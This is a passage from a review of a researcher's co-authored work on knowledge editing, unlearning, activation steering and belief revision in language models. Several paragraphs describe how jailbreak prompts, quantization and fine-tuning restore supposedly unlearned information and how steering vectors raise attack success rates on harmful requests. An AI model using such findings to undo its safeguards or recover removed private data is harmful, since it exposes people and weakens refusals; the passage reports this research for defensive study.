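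The work led to a new editing method in *CaKE* by Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), with Deng as fifth of seven authors. They first examined how models answer two-step questions without writing out the steps. When a model completes the sentence "The river that runs through the capital of Australia is the", early layers find the capital, middle layers carry it to the end of the sentence, and later layers find its river. To test this account, they replaced the model's internal representation of the intermediate answer. For example, in a question about the currency used where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced France with China. The output changed accordingly in 85% of cases with Llama 3 8B and 97% with Qwen2.5 7B.

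This explains why editing one part of the network often fails. ROME edits an early layer. Given the prompt "The capital of the country with the Great Barrier Reef is", the model may identify Australia only after that layer, so it never uses the edit and answers "Canberra". Another method, WISE, edits a late layer. In the river question, the model has already retrieved Canberra before reaching that layer, so it names Canberra's river.

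CaKE trains the model on tasks that require the new fact at different stages. One task, adapted to the invented edit, might read: "In a book about cities, Perth is on page 6 and Canberra on page 72. On which page is the capital of Australia?" The model must retrieve Perth early enough to use it. In another, Australia is the green country on a map and the model must name the capital of the green country, so it needs the fact later. Training uses LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and adds small trainable matrices, in this case to every layer.

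The test was MQuAKE, whose questions take two to four steps to answer. On one version, Llama 3 8B edited with ROME got 86.8% of the single steps right but only 17.6% of the full questions. AlphaEdit, which protects other facts during an edit, scored 10.1% on the full questions, so that protection did not help the model use the new fact. Ordinary LoRA training on the new fact scored 27.6%. CaKE scored 57.3% and left scores on general tests almost unchanged.

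Across the tests, Yao and colleagues reported that CaKE beat the best competing method by an average of 20 percentage points. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3 70B, the one large model they tried, where CaKE beat ordinary LoRA by 12, 13 and 4 points on the three versions of MQuAKE. They lacked the computing power to run most of the other methods on that model. They also tested only direct answers. A model that writes out its reasoning can handle each step separately, which needs a simpler circuit, although Yao and colleagues noted that inconsistent steps still occur.

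### ReLearn: replacing an answer instead of suppressing it

Unlearning removes chosen information, such as a person's address, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the information. Two common methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), train the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability.

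In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explained why this damages the model's language. Haoming Xu is the first of ten authors and Deng the fifth. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises others, which Xu and colleagues called the "probability seesaw effect". Suppose a model completes "Carlos lives in" with "Bogotá" at 70%, "Colombia" at 20% and everything else at 10%. Lowering the probability of "Bogotá" makes "Colombia" the most likely answer, which still reveals his country. Lowering that too spreads the probability over irrelevant tokens, and the model may repeat a word such as "at".

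ReLearn trains the model to give a different answer to sensitive questions. Another LLM rewrites each question in several ways and writes a relevant but vague reply. For a question about how fans can contact someone, the reply might mention "conventional electronic communication channels" without giving an address. A check then rejects replies that introduce new private details. The training data also includes general questions and examples of the knowledge the model should keep.

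On KnowUnDo, a privacy dataset, ReLearn with Llama 2 7B had a forgetting rate of 88% and a retention rate of 74% for other knowledge. The best version of NPO had rates of 99% and 45%. GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers about the forgotten material at 4.94 out of 5 for ReLearn and 1.12 for NPO. On TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors, ReLearn's rates were 81% for forgetting and 98% for retention.

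Methods that break the model score too well on the forgetting rate, because it counts any answer without the key details as forgotten, including nonsense. Even so, ReLearn did not reach the forgetting threshold on 12% of the KnowUnDo questions, which could matter a great deal if the information is private. ReLearn held up better than NPO in two other tests. A jailbreak prompt, meant to get around the model's restrictions, reduced the forgetting rate by 9.1% for NPO but raised it by 6.9% for ReLearn. Storing the parameters less precisely brought back some of the information that NPO had suppressed, but this did not happen with ReLearn.

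### Second place and a warning about the scores

An overlapping team entered the unlearning competition at SemEval-2025, part of a series of shared language-processing tasks. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describes the entry; Deng is seventh of nine authors. The system used NPO, the kind of method that ReLearn had criticised, with extra training to protect other knowledge. The team trained one model that forgot too much and another that forgot too little, then merged them. For each parameter, the merge dropped small changes, chose the dominant direction of change and averaged the changes in that direction.

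The system came second of 26 teams with an overall score of 0.487, compared with the winner's 0.706. It had scored 0.806 in the team's own tests. Most of the difference came from a membership inference test, which is meant to detect whether a given text was in the training data. There the system scored 0.997 in the team's tests and 0.048 in the competition, possibly because the datasets differed.

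Xu and colleagues then showed that a good score could be misleading. When asked for a person's email address, their model replied "6 6 6 6", and it gave the same reply when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Its score on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35. They warned that the membership test could still give a nearly ideal result for such a model. Measures of word overlap can miss a leak, because a long answer with different wording can still contain the secret address.

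The information may also be easy to restore. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning unlearned models on the material they were supposed to have lost. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or IDK, which trains them to answer "I don't know", recovered it rapidly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but did not match retraining without the material. Like IDK, ReLearn trains a replacement answer, so it may share this weakness.

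Xu and colleagues had argued in the SemEval paper that researchers should concentrate on removing information on demand and testing the result properly, and should not overload unlearning with goals such as resistance to relearning. That is reasonable for a model available only through a company's service, because outsiders cannot freely retrain it. But anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public, so resistance to relearning is a large part of removing information from such a model.

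## Steering models and the return to Zhejiang University, 2025–2026

Deng's homepage still listed her Singapore post in June 2026, two months after she took up her professorship at Zhejiang University. A team profile from the university's College of Artificial Intelligence names her as head of the ZJUNLP team. The team and its software, such as the EasyEdit toolkit for knowledge editing, existed before she took up the post. She is also an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Audio, Speech and Language Processing* and has been a senior area chair for two leading language-processing conferences, ACL (2026) and EMNLP (2025 and 2026).

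Much of her work since 2025 concerns steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs, whereas DINM and ReLearn changed the parameters. A simple way to make a model more cheerful is to record its activations at one layer for cheerful and for gloomy answers, then subtract the gloomy average from the cheerful one. The result is a steering vector v, which the system adds to the activation h whenever the model runs:

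steered activation = h + m × v

The number m sets the strength, and a negative m makes the model gloomier.

### AutoSteer: steering only when an input looks harmful

A model that accepts both images and text can receive a harmful request through either, or through a harmless sentence paired with a harmful picture. Steering every answer towards refusal would reduce the danger but might also spoil ordinary answers. *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented AutoSteer, which steers only when it detects a risk. Lyucheng Wu is the first of the seven authors, and Deng, then still in Singapore, is the last and the corresponding author.

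AutoSteer first needs a layer whose activations separate safe inputs from harmful ones. Wu and colleagues took pairs of similar sentences, one safe and one toxic, and subtracted the safe activation from the toxic one at each layer. They then compared these differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The average over all pairs of differences is the layer's safety awareness score:

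score of a layer = average of cos(δᵢ, δⱼ), where δ = h(toxic) − h(safe)

A high score means that toxicity shifts the activations in a similar direction across topics. DINM selected a layer by the size of the difference for a single request, so an unusual request could affect the selection more.

The second component is a probe, a small network that reads the activation at the chosen layer and estimates the probability that the input is toxic. Wu and colleagues trained it on 3,000 toxic and 3,000 safe examples. If the estimate reaches 0.5, AutoSteer turns on the third component, the refusal head, which is a matrix trained to make the model reply "I am sorry, but I can't assist with that". It changes the model's scores for possible next tokens by transforming the vectors used to compute them.

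The table compares AutoSteer with the original models and with a refusal head that is always on. The first four rows give the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful inputs that produced a harmful response. The last two give accuracy on general tests, also as a percentage.

| Test | LLaVA-OV: original | Always on | AutoSteer | Chameleon: original | Always on | AutoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
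| VLSafe, harmful text | 60.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 67.8 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| ToViLaG+, harmful text | 44.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| ToViLaG+, harmful image | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 29.3 | 43.7 |
| ToViLaG+, both | 30.0 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 56.1 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 61.8 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| MMMU | 48.4 | 47.8 | 48.4 | – | – | – |

AutoSteer blocked most attacks and left accuracy unchanged. But constant steering blocked more attacks and lowered accuracy by at most one point, so these tests are only weak evidence for steering selectively. Chameleon's 6% score on RealWorldQA is too low to show whether steering harmed its abilities.

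AutoSteer did little against harmful images in Chameleon. No layer's activations separated them well from safe images, so the probe could not reliably detect them. LLaVA-OV's perfect score on images warrants some caution, because its refusal head was trained on other images from the same collection.

Stronger steering did not always make answers safer. In one example, the user asked how to steal people's skis. Weak steering made the answer more detailed, and somewhat stronger steering made the model change the subject. A further increase brought back an unsafe answer, and the model refused only when the steering was stronger still. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), which compares AutoSteer with another method, reports that lowering the probe's threshold let fewer attacks through but made the models less useful.

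### Fine-tuning and steering as one kind of change

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, asked why control tends to damage a model's answers. Ziwen Xu is the first of the twelve authors and Deng the ninth; Haiwen Hong and Ningyu Zhang are the corresponding authors. They began with a calculation that occurs throughout an LLM. It multiplies an activation h by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. Fine-tuning, LoRA and steering all fit one formula:

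new activation = (W + m × ΔW) × h + (b + m × Δb)

Fine-tuning a layer can change both W and b. LoRA changes W by adding the product of two small matrices. The effect of changing W depends on the input, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, which is equivalent to changing b.

Xu and colleagues then measured two effects of control. Preference is how far the model favours an answer with the wanted quality over a matching answer without it. Utility is its ability to produce a coherent answer to the request at all. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the two answers, then:

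preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose a model is asked for a restaurant review, and the probability is 30% for a favourable text and 30% for a matching unfavourable one. (Real probabilities for whole texts are far smaller.) Its preference is 0 and its utility is 0.4. Moderate steering changes the probabilities to 40% and 4%, which raises preference to 2.3 and lowers utility to −0.2. If very strong steering reduces them to 1% and 0.1%, preference is still 2.3, but utility falls to −4.5 because nearly all the probability has gone to other text. That text may be nonsense, but it may also include good reviews with different wording, which this measure counts as failures.

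They tested the methods on two openly available models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. As m increased from zero, preference rose almost in a straight line, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and fell as the steering grew stronger in either direction. The curves had similar shapes for fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors.

To explain this, Xu and colleagues proposed that a model's usual activations lie in a limited region that its later layers have learned to handle. A small push changes the answer's character while keeping the activation near this region, but a large push moves it outside, where the later layers produce unreliable text. A formula based on this idea fitted most of the curves closely. But the formula has nine adjustable numbers for preference and eight for utility, so other explanations might fit equally well.

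They also used the analysis to design a training method, SPLIT. If L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the two answers, which fall as the answers become more probable, SPLIT minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ × max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility. The last term pushes the model towards the wanted answer until that answer leads the other by a margin θ. The other Greek letters are weights. On the AxBench test, which combines how strongly the output shows the wanted quality, how fluent it is and how well it follows the request, SPLIT beat the best competing method in four of six comparisons. RePS, another trained method, scored slightly higher in the other two, both on Gemma.

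### Control fades as the instructions become more specific

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark for comparing loose goals, such as making a model sound more independent, with strict ones, such as making it use a particular word. The paper has eleven authors. Ziwen Xu and Kewei Xu share first authorship, and Deng is the last and corresponding author.

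SteerEval covers personality, sentiment and features of language, each at three levels. For a personality that values autonomy, the levels are:

1. What to express: the answer should favour autonomy.
2. How to express it: the answer should present decisions as the person's own choice.
3. Which words to use: the answer should include "self-authored".

There are eight such targets at each level in each domain. GPT-4.1 mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the target, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if any one of them is low. The table gives this overall score for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains. DiffMean subtracts average activations as in the cheerful example, PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and RePS trains the vector.

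| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| PCA vector | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |

Two of the vectors did about as well as prompting at the first level. At the third level, DiffMean had almost no effect and RePS lost more than a third of its score, while prompting worked as well as before. On Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, RePS's score fell further, to about 1.0.

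Xu and colleagues related the three levels to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between a system's goal, its procedure and its physical form. The comparison helps organise the targets but does not explain why steering fails. Steering may fail because a constant push in one direction works better for a quality that runs through a whole answer, such as enthusiasm, than for a word that needs to appear only once.

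The scores are approximate because another language model assigned them, even at the third level, where a text search could have checked for the word. Each test also used a single request with one target. Still, the gap is large enough to favour a prompt when an operator needs exact wording. The case for steering is stronger when the goal is a broad tendency, or when users might get the model to ignore its instructions.

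### When steering weakens a model's safety

Steering vectors can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models on harmful requests while steering them towards traits such as openness or agreement with the user. The attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points for some traits and fell by as much as 50 for others. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak prompt raised it to 80%.

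They traced much of this to the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. A steering vector that points partly against this direction makes refusal less likely. In the five larger models, but not the smallest, the overlap between the two directions predicted the effect on safety very closely. Li and colleagues then removed the overlap from the steering vectors. For example, if refusal lies along the first coordinate, the vector (−2, 5) becomes (0, 5). In those five models, this reduced the average effect on attack success by only about 15–25%, probably because refusal does not depend on a single direction.

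A follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), suggests that much of the damage is avoidable. Li and Kasneci trained a system to find a harmful direction in a steering vector whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests, while limiting both the loss of the intended effect and any increase in refusals of harmless requests. On Qwen2.5 14B, steering had raised the average attack success rate from 9.0% to 26.8%, and the corrected vectors lowered it to 7.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering had raised the rate from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the corrected vectors lowered it to 2.3%, slightly above the rate without steering.

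These experiments did not include AutoSteer, whose matrix specifically trains the model to refuse. They matter more for *Why Steering Works* and SteerEval, which score answers on relevance, coherence and expression of the target. A steered model can score well on all three while fluently carrying out a harmful request, so any use of the methods from either work needs a separate safety test.

### When a model should change its mind

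In a long conversation, a model has to revise its conclusions when it learns something relevant and keep them when it does not. The GPT-3.5 agents that Deng and her co-authors studied in Singapore sometimes abandoned a right answer after reading wrong ones. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in two puzzles where a program can work out the correct conclusion at every step. Haoming Xu and Weihong Xu share first authorship of the nine-author paper, and Deng is the last and corresponding author.

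In one puzzle, the model must find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Suppose the only candidates are "the numbers ascend" and "their sum is greater than 10". If (3, 8, 1) fits the rule, only the second candidate remains, because the numbers add up to 12 but do not ascend. In the other puzzle, the model uses instrument readings to find a fault in an electrical circuit. The paper calls the set of remaining candidates the model's "belief state". The term refers to the list the model writes down and does not imply conviction or experience.

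The study separates three failures:

- Failed stay: new evidence leaves the correct list unchanged, but the model's list is wrong. In the example, learning that (4, 9, 2) also fits should change nothing.
- Failed update: a correction changes the correct list, but the model does not follow. If (3, 8, 1) turns out not to fit after all, the model should restore the first candidate and drop the second.
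- Failed isolation: the model is right until someone adds irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority.

Xu and colleagues ran each test several times and counted it as failed if the model made the error even once. Qwen2.5 7B failed at least 97% of the tests in every category. The newer Qwen3.5 9B failed between 43% and 95%, depending on the category. Telling the models how to keep track of the evidence helped in some cases and made others worse.

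Reinforcement learning worked better. The model produced several answers to each puzzle, and training favoured those with higher rewards. The reward was the number of candidates in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If the correct list had two candidates and the model listed both plus a wrong one, the reward would be two thirds.

This cut failure rates by 70.9% on average, across both models and both puzzles. The average includes tests on the puzzle that a model had not trained on. After training only on number rules, Qwen3.5 9B had these failure rates, in per cent:

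| Failure | Rules: before | Rules: after | Circuits: before | Circuits: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 47.0 | 6.0 | 43.2 | 20.0 |
| Update | 60.0 | 8.0 | 62.7 | 21.4 |
| Isolation | 83.7 | 18.6 | 95.4 | 34.9 |

The model also became better at ignoring irrelevant text, although its training contained none. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. But both puzzles ask for a list of candidates that fit the evidence, so improvement that carries over from one to the other is weaker evidence about open conversation.

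Steering reproduced part of the gain. Xu and colleagues took cases that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations. Adding this vector to the original model cut failure rates by 46.1% on average across the two puzzles. The vectors came from the number puzzle but also worked on circuits, which is good evidence that training changed something the puzzles have in common. Steering is less useful as a substitute for training, because making the vectors requires a trained model. Each kind of failure also had its own vector, and the researchers chose when in the conversation to add it, whereas an ordinary user would not know which failure was coming.

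Xu and colleagues warned against making models too stable. The puzzles label evidence clearly, but a real user may mix a correction with a preference or a complaint. A model trained to filter out too much could ignore the correction.

### Memory and training data for agents

Deng is also the last author of several recent papers on agents. *EM²Mem* (2026), by Yijun Chen and colleagues, uses events, the subject of Deng's doctorate, to help a model answer questions about long videos. It stores images, speech and facts together under the event they belong to. On three tests, its average accuracy was 2.0, 2.4 and 3.7 points higher than that of the best competing memory system.

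In *Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization* (2026), Yujie Luo and colleagues let an LLM agent prepare training data for another model. The agent planned and generated the data, then revised it based on how well the other model performed after training. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the other model improved by 57.29%.

### Public statements on risk

Deng's public views on AI risk are known only from joint papers, so her co-authors share them. Wu and colleagues wrote that someone could reverse AutoSteer to make a model more toxic, and recommended oversight and access controls. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues warned that people could use such methods to manipulate users or spread misleading text, and called for human oversight and monitoring. Some of that paper's own tests give a method a higher score the more it makes a model seek power, which shows how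 easily control can serve good or harmful purposes. *SteerEval* recommended monitoring safety and checking that a steered model keeps its abilities. These remarks cover misuse and unreliable behaviour, but not how governments should regulate AI.
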